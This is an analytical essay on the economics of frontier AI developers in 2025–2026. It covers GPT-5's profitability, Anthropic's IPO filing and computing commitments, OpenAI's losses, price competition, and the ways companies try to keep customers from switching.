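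Some of what OpenAI spent before August also helped it build later models. Suppose half of the development spending in any period goes towards the next model. Half of GPT-5's $4.3 billion then counts towards its successor, but half of the roughly $3.3 billion that OpenAI spent in the preceding period of the same length counts towards GPT-5. Its cost therefore falls only to about $3.8 billion. Sharing costs between models lowers the cost of any one model by less than it seems to, because each model also takes on part of the cost of earlier ones.

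A model loses about 96% of its value in a year, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that the know-how a company carries forward into its next models loses only 40% to 50%. A company that spends mostly on this know-how is therefore in a much better position than one that spends the same amount on a single model, though no AI company publishes how its spending divides between the two.

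Choosing the four months before launch is more debatable. OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 for much longer, and earlier models such as o1 helped it develop GPT-5's reasoning. When spending is growing fast, an earlier period of the same length has a lower development cost. Amodei's example compares each year's sales with the previous year's development cost. At the study's growth rate, OpenAI spent about $2.7 billion on development between August and December 2024, so a gross profit of $2 billion a year later would have covered about three quarters of it. The $2 billion covers the full cost of a period of the same length only if one goes back more than 16 months.

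Anthropic does better on the one-year comparison. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it made $1.8 billion of gross profit in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. That was less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing power for development that year. But its total spending on computing power in 2024, including inference, was probably about $1.7 billion, if spending grew at a steady rate from $433 million in 2023 to $6.8 billion in 2025. Gross profit in 2025 would have covered that, but not also the salaries of the people who developed the models. So Amodei's claim may be roughly right for his company's computing costs, if a year is the right delay.

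Development can take a year even at companies that now replace their main models every few months, because a company can have several models in progress at once. For a company that releases models regularly, what matters is whether this month's gross profit covers the development spending of some earlier month, and how much earlier. Releasing models twice as often shortens each model's life, but it also halves the development spending each one has to recover.

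Another problem is that the study measures OpenAI's whole product range. Some customers would have kept paying for ChatGPT if GPT-5 had never come out, so counting all of their payments as GPT-5's revenue makes it look more profitable than it was. But the costs also include products that have little to do with GPT-5, which makes it look less profitable. Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, used about $250 million of computing power by the study's rough estimate and brought in very little. Leaving it out would raise the gross margin by about four points.

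Free users matter more, because serving them took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If only the cost of paying users counted, the gross margin would be 60% to 67% and the gross profit $3.6 billion to $4 billion, still below either estimate of the development cost. That calculation also leaves out the cost of free users, which OpenAI has to pay either way. Free use brings ChatGPT many of its subscribers, so it's reasonable to call it marketing, but then the recovery condition has to subtract marketing.

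That could make the result much worse. If operating profit before development is zero, a model never recovers any of its development cost, however long it lasts. Sevilla and colleagues think gross profit is the better guide to the long run because marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue. They also note that free users could start to bring in money. OpenAI was beginning to show them advertisements and projected revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030, which would come to roughly $2 billion to $15 billion a year even with no new users.

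None of these adjustments alone brings GPT-5 to break-even, but leaving out free users and counting development costs with a one-year delay would together do so. The central finding is therefore fairly robust for the four months the study covers, but it is weak evidence about later models, which were released when OpenAI's revenue was much higher.

### The final training run and the rest of the cost

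Quoted figures for a model's cost often cover only the final training run, which produces the model that is sold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power for a frontier run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. GPT-5's gross profit would have repaid $500 million in a month. The claim that every model covers its own cost is easy to defend if "cost" means only the final run, and Amodei's example of a model trained for $100 million could be read that way.

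Most development spending goes on things other than the final training run, chiefly experiments, many of which fail. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows how much the cost of that run can differ from total development spending. A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant, in post-training. Until about 2024, companies used roughly a hundred times as much computing power on pretraining as on post-training. Then new methods made post-training far more productive. In the article's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

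GPT-5's final training run was therefore probably smaller than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total spending on computing power for development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because learning to use the new methods took many experiments. Someone looking only at the final run would have wrongly concluded that models were getting cheaper to develop.

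Anthropic described its own models similarly in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic later clarified that this number includes post-training, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One commenter replied that the largest models, such as Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

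An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $170 million. Anthropic spent 24 times as much on computing power for development in 2025. Research and development took most of its $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

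Kaplan's data also suggest that several models can share one expensive stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. They may have shared much of their pretraining, in which case the later two cost less than a model built from scratch. Charging the whole pretraining run to Claude 3.5 would make it look expensive, and charging it in full to each model would count it three times.

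### Losses that come from growth

Defenders of the AI companies argue that the losses come from growth in computing power and would end if that growth slowed. Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing power to serve customers and 50 to develop its next model. At a gross margin of 50%, customers pay twice the cost of serving them, which covers all 100 units, so the company breaks even before salaries and other costs.

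The company expects demand to triple next year, which will take 150 units to serve. It wants to spend as much on developing next year's model as on running it, so it needs 150 units for development now, plus 50 for today's customers. Its customers still pay for 100, so it loses the cost of the other 100. If demand then stopped growing, the company could cut development to match, and the loss would disappear without any improvement in price or margin.

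Computing budgets are growing at about the rate in this example. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Computing costs took 58% of revenue that quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year, according to *The finances of AI* (Epoch AI).

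The GPT-5 study's figures can be used to estimate how much of a loss comes from growth in development spending. At the study's growth rate, OpenAI spent about $6.3 billion on development while GPT-5 was on sale, $4.3 billion more than its gross profit. Had spending stayed at the average rate of the months before launch, it would have been about $4.8 billion and the gap $2.8 billion, so growth over those few months explains about a third of the gap. If sales come a year after development, growth explains more than four fifths of it, because spending a year earlier exceeded the gross profit by only $0.7 billion. The growth explanation therefore depends on the same uncertain delay as the claim that each model is profitable.

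Growth will probably have to slow eventually. The leading laboratories have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably still use less than half, but could use a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's production of chips.

A lack of money is less likely to stop them soon, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors have committed to lend $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip designer Broadcom promises to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of these loans if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion wanted 8.5%.

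These leases also weaken the argument that losses would end as soon as growth slowed. Anthropic would still owe five years of payments on chips it had ordered for a larger business. It could use the chips for inference instead of development, but only if enough customers wanted the tokens.

### What would happen if a company slowed down

Amodei described two ways the cycle of ever larger models could end. Models might become too large to expand further, leaving the company with a very large and profitable business. Or they might stop improving, and the company would take a one-time loss on a model no better than the last.

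In the invented example, suppose D costs $27 billion to develop but earns only the $13.5 billion of gross profit that C did. The one-time loss of $13.5 billion would be more than twice the combined profits of A, B and C. When each model costs three times as much as the last, the latest one always costs more than all its predecessors together, so a company can lose money overall even after a long run of profitable models.

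The main objection to the more optimistic outcome is that rivals would catch up. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* argues that Amodei's example leaves out open-weight models, which could match a $10 billion model within six months and end the period when it sells at a high price. In the invented example, suppose the company stops expanding after C and then spends $9 billion a year on development. If it keeps its customers and prices, it earns a profit of $4.5 billion a year. If rivals match it and it has to cut prices by 40% to keep the same sales volume, revenue falls from $27 billion to $16.2 billion. Inference still costs $13.5 billion, so gross profit is $2.7 billion and the company loses $6.3 billion a year after development spending.

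*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses a model of demand in which an AI model loses market share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. If the whole industry improved half as fast, a frontier model's share would take about 24 weeks to halve instead of 12. In a market that had stopped growing, its lifetime revenue would double from about four months' revenue at its starting rate to eight. The next model would also cost less to develop. A company that slowed down alone would save on development too, but its models would lose share as fast as before, and it would have fewer new ones to win customers back.

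A company that slows down because its own money runs out would therefore be in trouble, while a general shortage of money might leave the survivors better off. Some of the rivals that would catch up also depend on investors. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing power for development in the first nine months of 2025, against revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $27 million. Both went public in January 2026 and would struggle to keep up that spending if investors lost interest. Google could continue for longer because it has advertising income.

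## What the 2026 accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

The GPT-5 estimate relied on press reports, but Anthropic now publishes its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, contains the first detailed accounts from a company whose main business is selling frontier models. A week later Anthropic added unaudited results for July to September. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above its expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)).

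### Revenue and computing costs by quarter

The table shows Anthropic's revenue and its spending on computing for both inference and research. The recent figures come from Sacra. The earlier computing costs are calculated from ratios and growth rates that Parekh (2026) in *AI* and Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* took from the filing.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
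|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | $0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of spending on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

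Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out such donations and the shares it gives employees. By that measure, its profit was 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so whether the forecast came true depends on which costs are included.

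Anthropic's second quarter may look better than it was. The newsletter Analytics Drift notes that SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, charged it a reduced rate in May and June. Half price for those two months would have saved Anthropic $1.25 billion, more than its operating profit for the quarter. But if Anthropic's accountants spread the discount over the life of the contract, it would explain very little of that profit.

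Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion over nine months. It spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half because it rents nearly all its computing power.

### Why the reported loss was about $80 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Operations accounted for only $693 million of the loss. Most of the rest came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

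Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can exchange the loan for 2% of its shares, when the company is worth $500 billion. If the company's value doubles, those shares are worth $20 billion. A company that reports such loans at their current value must then show a $20 billion debt and a $10 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing and will settle the debt by issuing shares.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. According to Parekh, revaluing notes and similar instruments added $72.4 billion to the first-half loss, and revaluing agreements to sell notes added another $8.8 billion. The same kind of revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

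The charge reflects a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who own less of the company because the noteholders got their stake cheaply. But it grows when investors value Anthropic more highly, so it isn't evidence that Claude costs more to make than customers pay for it. The operating figures are the relevant ones for that question.

### How the filing treats development costs

Anthropic doesn't publish a profit or loss for each model, so the filing doesn't show whether every model earns back its costs. American accounting rules generally require a company to deduct research costs from its profits as it spends the money, but let it spread the cost of a factory over many years. The quarter's operating results therefore subtract the cost of developing new models from the revenue from old ones.

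Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing costs, but Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026)). The $9.7 billion probably also includes researchers' pay. If so, it is consistent with the operating loss, and the last cost in the table can be found by subtraction.

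| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving customers | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Selling, administration and everything else | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

These figures imply a gross margin of about 85%, up from about 12% a year earlier and above the 70% that outsiders had estimated. The 85% may be too high. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so it must record the share that Amazon or Google keeps as a cost. If it records that share, or the cost of computing for free users, as a selling expense, the 85% overstates its gross margin.

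In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $13.9 billion of gross profit and spent $9.7 billion on research and development. It would have covered that spending even if its gross margin had been much lower, as long as it stayed above 60%. The growing company in Amodei's example, by contrast, always spent more on its next model than the current one earned. OpenAI's gross profit while GPT-5 was its main model covered less than half of the estimated development cost.

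Anthropic reached this point because its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, a rate no company can sustain for long. Parekh notes that Anthropic expects growth to slow, possibly significantly. The comparison also leaves out $4.9 billion of other costs, after which the company roughly broke even.

### Who the customers are

Customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscribers brought in the rest. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and they accounted for 74% of revenue. A year earlier, there were 950 such customers. About 250 had spent more than $10 million.

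Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its nine-month revenue, though none provided more than a tenth. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit that quarter was about $2.5 billion, so it would have made an adjusted loss if all five had left and its costs had not fallen.

Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. If it enforced these rules strictly, it could lose some of that revenue.

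Large customers do leave. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product.

### How easily customers can leave

In June 2026 PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic the highest score for revenue quality among the five frontier companies it compared. It contrasted Anthropic with businesses that depend on consumers, who stay out of habit and not under contract. The filing weakens that contrast. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue has no long-term commitment behind it, and that customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice.

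Anthropic reports the revenue that customers have committed to pay as "remaining performance obligations". According to EconoTimes, the figure combines money received for services not yet delivered with amounts due under contracts the customer can't cancel. It was $10.8 billion at the end of June, equal to about 2.8 months of second-quarter revenue. By the end of September it had risen to $13.8 billion, but that was only 2.4 months of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend, but so far its other revenue has grown faster.

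Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year ago, counting those who left as zero, now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then. PitchBook had expected 140% to 170%. The rate is a better measure of growth than of loyalty, because a company could lose half of its customers and still reach 900% if the other half spent eighteen times as much.

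The accounts also show some signs of price competition. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million, or a little over 3%, between the second and third quarters. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut token prices. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the filing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

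### The computing commitments

Customers can leave at short notice, but Anthropic has promised to buy computing power for up to two decades. Estimates of the total differ because they include different contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the October filing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic couldn't cancel $441 billion (70%). Mowshowitz's estimate was roughly $800 billion. The November update raised the total to about $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after September.

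Google accounts for the largest part of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business and about $161 billion to five-year leases of Google's chips, which it arranged through Broadcom.

Some of this may never fall due. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书*, on the Chinese business site Yicai, that about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a partner finding finance, finishing a data centre or getting regulatory approval. This dependence also means that capacity Anthropic needs could arrive late or cost more if its partners can't borrow.

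Anthropic is committed to paying about $69.8 billion for computing in the twelve months to September 2027. To keep computing at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in that period. That is about 50% more than its *annualized revenue* (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at the end of October, which Sacra estimates at $80 billion. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would require about $200 billion of yearly revenue at the same percentage.

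Kahn's objection in Fortune is that Anthropic's costs are fixed years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. So far, demand has grown fast enough that this hasn't mattered. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### What a 20% fall in revenue would do

Anthropic recently cut its prices by a fifth. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 costs $8, compared with $10 for Fable 5.1. If customers didn't use the models more, revenue from them would fall by 20%, but Anthropic would need as many chips as before.

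The third-quarter figures can show how a fall of that size would affect the whole company. Computing costs were $9.9 billion, and an adjusted profit margin of 15% leaves about $4.6 billion for all other costs.

| $ billion | Third quarter as reported | Revenue falls 20%, costs stay the same | Revenue falls 20%, other costs also fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Computing | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
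| Other costs | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Adjusted profit | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of revenue | 15% | −6% | about 0% |

With all costs fixed, a 20% fall in revenue lowers the margin by 21 percentage points. If the company could cut its other spending by a fifth, it would just about break even. With 20% more revenue and the same costs, the margin would be 29%, which is why a company that expects to grow signs such contracts.

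Computing costs can't fall in the table, but Anthropic could have cut some of them in the third quarter. About half of its computing bill came from short-term contracts, and it could have let some of those lapse. If customers had used less and Anthropic had dropped $2 billion of short-term computing, it would still have earned about 8%. It couldn't offset a price cut this way, because the same number of tokens would still need the same chips.

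Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. This should lower its cost per token, but it will be able to cancel less of its capacity.

On 30 September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. With the money from the share sale, that would cover roughly the next two years of computing commitments even without any revenue. The danger is a later year when the payments are much larger and demand has disappointed. Anthropic could try to rent out chips it didn't need, but if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, few companies would want them.

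### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion (capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, compared with about $14.4 billion at Anthropic on revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025, though part of the difference may come from costs that the adjusted figure excludes.

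Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. It had one of the two or three best models on sale during those months, so having a top model doesn't guarantee growing sales. Use could still have grown while revenue stayed flat, because OpenAI has been cutting its API prices aggressively.

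The gap in revenue is smaller than it appears from these numbers. In September many outlets reported $70 billion for OpenAI, a figure that Axios later explained counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis, OpenAI's $70 billion compares with an estimated $80 billion for Anthropic. The accounting difference doesn't affect the gap in profits, because a partner's share that is left out of revenue is also left out of costs.

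Much of the difference probably comes from the companies' customers. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, while Anthropic gets most of its money from businesses that pay for every token. OpenAI may also be spending more on research, but the reported figures don't break down its costs.

### What the margins prove

Anthropic's high gross margin could mean that customers think Claude and Claude Code are worth paying extra for. If so, its models are not close substitutes for cheaper ones, at least in the work that businesses pay most for. The filing shows large customers that kept raising their spending, which fits this explanation.

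The margin could also result from the chip shortage. A company whose chips are all busy gains nothing by undercutting a rival, as in Kreps and Scheinkman's model of sellers with limited capacity. Chips are scarce enough that Anthropic paid significantly more for computing at short notice, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because it couldn't serve them. If the shortage explains the margin, prices will fall towards cost once the data centres now on order are running.

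A shortage of chips can raise a company's profit. Suppose a company rents a chip for $2 an hour on an old contract, while a new short-term contract costs $4 an hour. It sells the tokens from one hour for $5 and makes $3. It could have made $2 of that by renting the chip to somebody else, so only $1 comes from its model.

About $4.9 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing costs fell outside its short-term contracts. The company doesn't publish how much more expensive short-term computing is. If it costs 50% more, paying short-term prices for all computing would have added about $2.4 billion in costs and removed nearly all of the $2.5 billion adjusted profit. The 85% gross margin is less sensitive to computing costs. Doubling the cost of serving customers in the first half would have lowered it only to about 71%.

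Apart from the benefit of old contracts, a shortage could help Anthropic by leaving rivals without the chips to serve its customers, which would keep token prices high. The accounts don't measure this effect.

Two facts count against the chip shortage as the main explanation. Hosts of open-weight models need chips too, yet the average price of their tokens on OpenRouter fell by 70% during 2026, while closed models kept a large premium. OpenAI also faces the shortage and loses money, but this is weaker evidence because its loss includes spending on research and free users, and its gross margin for 2026 isn't public.

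Mowshowitz's impression is that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because people disliked several Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he notes that summer may also be a slow season. If he is right, customers respond quickly when a rival catches up, and margins depend on staying ahead. thomaaaskirk makes the same argument about the future in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, adding that if progress slowed, AI companies' margins might come to resemble those of an electricity company. But even in that weak quarter Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, so new business far outweighed any loss of customers.

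Later accounts could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful evidence will come when short-term computing costs about the same as long-term computing, which would mean the shortage is over. If the shortage has kept prices high, gross margins should then fall at all the frontier companies at about the same time. If customers pay for better products, a company's margin should fall only when its models fall behind competitors' models. OpenAI's share sale, which Parekh expects in 2027, would add a second set of accounts to compare, provided they report the cost of serving paying customers separately from research and free use.

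Anthropic could help by publishing how many of the customers who joined each year are still paying and how much they spend, especially in the months after a rival releases a better model. It already estimates how much price cuts and discounts reduce its revenue each quarter. If that figure, $600 million, grows much faster than sales once chips are plentiful, the chip shortage was holding prices up.

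## How AI companies try to keep customers from leaving

Anthropic's margin in 2026 may come from scarce chips or from products that customers prefer. New data centres could end the chip shortage, leaving only the products to support the margin. In their July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur treat the shortage as temporary and expect lasting profits to come only from products built on top of the model.

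### Why selling inference may not pay

Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits Bertrand's model of price competition unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform alike, and hundreds of benchmarks let buyers see this. The companies have similar costs because research methods spread quickly. They can serve customers anywhere, whereas a railway often owned the only line between two towns. If the leaders tried to keep prices high together, cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut them. Apple avoids this kind of competition by advertising how easy its products are to use, which is harder to compare than processor speed.

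The assumption that the models are alike is the weakest, because customers who use routers have paid several times as much for closed models as for open-weight models with similar scores.

The essay also discusses whether very high sales could make up for thin margins. Companies may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that in five years at a net margin of 5% would require annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

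This calculation seems to count the investment twice. Companies normally calculate net margin after deducting the cost of their buildings and chips, spread over their working lives. A $4 trillion investment spread over five years costs $800 billion a year. If running everything cost another $800 billion, revenue of about $1.7 trillion would cover both and leave a 5% margin. The larger figures are right only if the 5% also has to pay for the data centres, which is possible if prices fall close to running costs.

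### Railways, airlines and chip makers

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six industries that needed huge investment before they could sell much.

| Industry | What happened |
|---|---|
| Railways | US returns of about 15% a year up to 1860, counting indirect benefits, then more competition and many bankruptcies |
| Electricity | Competition and regulation left thin margins |
| Telecoms | Capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years in the late 1990s, prices crashed, and shares lost about $2 trillion |
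| Airlines | Typical net margins of 2% to 4%, often too low to repay investors |
| Cloud computing | Lasting margins, helped by fees for moving data out and contracts with committed spending |
| Chip making | Lasting margins for TSMC, the Taiwanese company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips |

Most of the gains from the first four went to the businesses that used them. Cloud companies and TSMC did better because customers found them hard to leave or had nowhere else to go. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. The essay attributes this to software costing nothing to copy, being expensive to switch away from, and staying useful long enough to spread its cost over many years. AI companies pay for every token they produce and replace their models within months, so high switching costs are the easiest of these advantages for them to match.

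Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, explains the history differently in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, emphasising limits on what infrastructure owners could do. US regulators eventually made railways charge by weight and distance, so a railway couldn't take a share of a farmer's profit. A railway also couldn't see which farms earned the most, and it would have struggled to run farms itself. Electricity and telephone companies faced similar limits.

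AI companies don't face the limits that railways did. No regulator caps the price of a token, and the companies can use API traffic to see which applications are succeeding and build their own versions. Kshirsagar concludes that they may capture gains that railways had to leave to others.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Railways went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873, before the first federal rate law in 1887, so competition could ruin them without regulation. Telecom prices crashed because companies had laid too much cable. But Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* attributes American railways' present profits to deregulation in the 1970s and 1980s, which fits Kshirsagar's account. Regulation can also protect profits. According to American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, US power companies earn more when they invest more because of how regulators set prices.

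Even on Kshirsagar's view, AI companies need customers who stay, because the freedom to charge any price is worth little if customers can go elsewhere. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic has to become so embedded in its clients' operations that leaving would be almost impossible.

### Stored memory and company documents

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations saves customers from explaining everything again, while a rival starts without that information. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compares what the main services stored in September. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity could all remember earlier conversations. ChatGPT's free plan allowed up to 1,500 characters of standing instructions and five files per project, while its paid plans allowed 5,000 characters and 25 or 40 files. Paying customers can therefore build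 up more material that they would have to move to a new service.

The material a business builds up with an AI assistant can include searchable copies of its documents, written procedures, tests and records of past work. OpenAI sells a feature called Company Knowledge, which lets ChatGPT draw on a firm's own information, and Anthropic targets the same kind of customer with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. But most of the information is already stored in systems that AI companies don't own, such as those of Salesforce and SAP. If the original documents stay there, a new assistant can read them too, and the customer loses only the searchable copies and whatever the old assistant had learned.

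Individuals can now move much of what an AI assistant remembers about them to another assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes two import tools introduced for Gemini in March 2026. One brings over the facts that another assistant has stored. The other accepts a ZIP file of the person's old conversations, so that someone who compared Barcelona hotels in ChatGPT can continue in Gemini. Google was still promoting both tools in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

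According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, Claude supplies a prompt that the user pastes into ChatGPT. ChatGPT then summarizes the information it has about the user, who copies the summary into Claude. This takes minutes, but Claude gets only what ChatGPT included in the summary.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also imports chat files and that most major services let people download their conversations. It also describes a tool that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, built to prove that people can move such data without giving up their privacy. *換AI不用重教一次！* (Business Next, 2026), a Taiwanese guide, explains how to move memories, conversations and Skills (reusable packaged instructions for an assistant) between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions,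 with limits that depend on the plan, device and account.

These tools make memory less effective at keeping consumers, though nobody has published how many people use them. They also give companies reasons to make it easier to leave their rivals. At the end of 2025, Google had about 12.5% of mobile assistant use and ChatGPT had about 79%, so Google had far more to gain from easier switching. The tools are much less useful to a business with thousands of documents and its own tests.

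### Agents that join a team

An agent can become harder to replace if a whole team relies on it. Anthropic released Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 for Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that everyone in a channel shares one Claude and gives it tasks by tagging it. Claude remembers relevant information from the channel and, if an administrator allows it, follows up on tasks that have gone quiet. Anthropic uses an internal version to write 65% of its product team's code.

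An agent that has followed a product team for a year may have information on why the team dropped a feature, which customer complained and who usually approves a change. A new agent would have to gather this again. Narayanan and Kapur warn that unless Anthropic makes that information portable, the customer has a digital employee it effectively can't fire. AI companies could also earn money from wage budgets, which are far larger than software budgets, by selling agents that do the work of staff. Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist for the same reason.

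Claude Tag's dependence on Slack limits its ability to keep customers from leaving. The conversations stay in Slack, which Salesforce owns, so a rival agent with permission could read the same channels and rebuild much of the information Claude had. For good security reasons, Anthropic also lets administrators restrict Claude's memory to particular channels, which keeps it from learning everything about the company. At launch the product was a beta, and Anthropic gave customers credits to try it.

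OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are for individuals. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on 2 December 2026 to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Other companies run the email and shopping accounts, and reconnecting them to a rival agent may take only minutes. Learning to trust the new agent may take longer, because few people will let it spend their money on the first day.

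### Developers and shared standards

Windows became more useful as people wrote more programs for it, and users who left lost those programs. OpenAI tried to create something similar with the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT that opened in January 2024. Narayanan and Kapur consider it a failure, and they think Claude's plugins are too few to keep anyone from leaving. A customised assistant often consists of instructions and a few files, so its author can easily copy it to another service.

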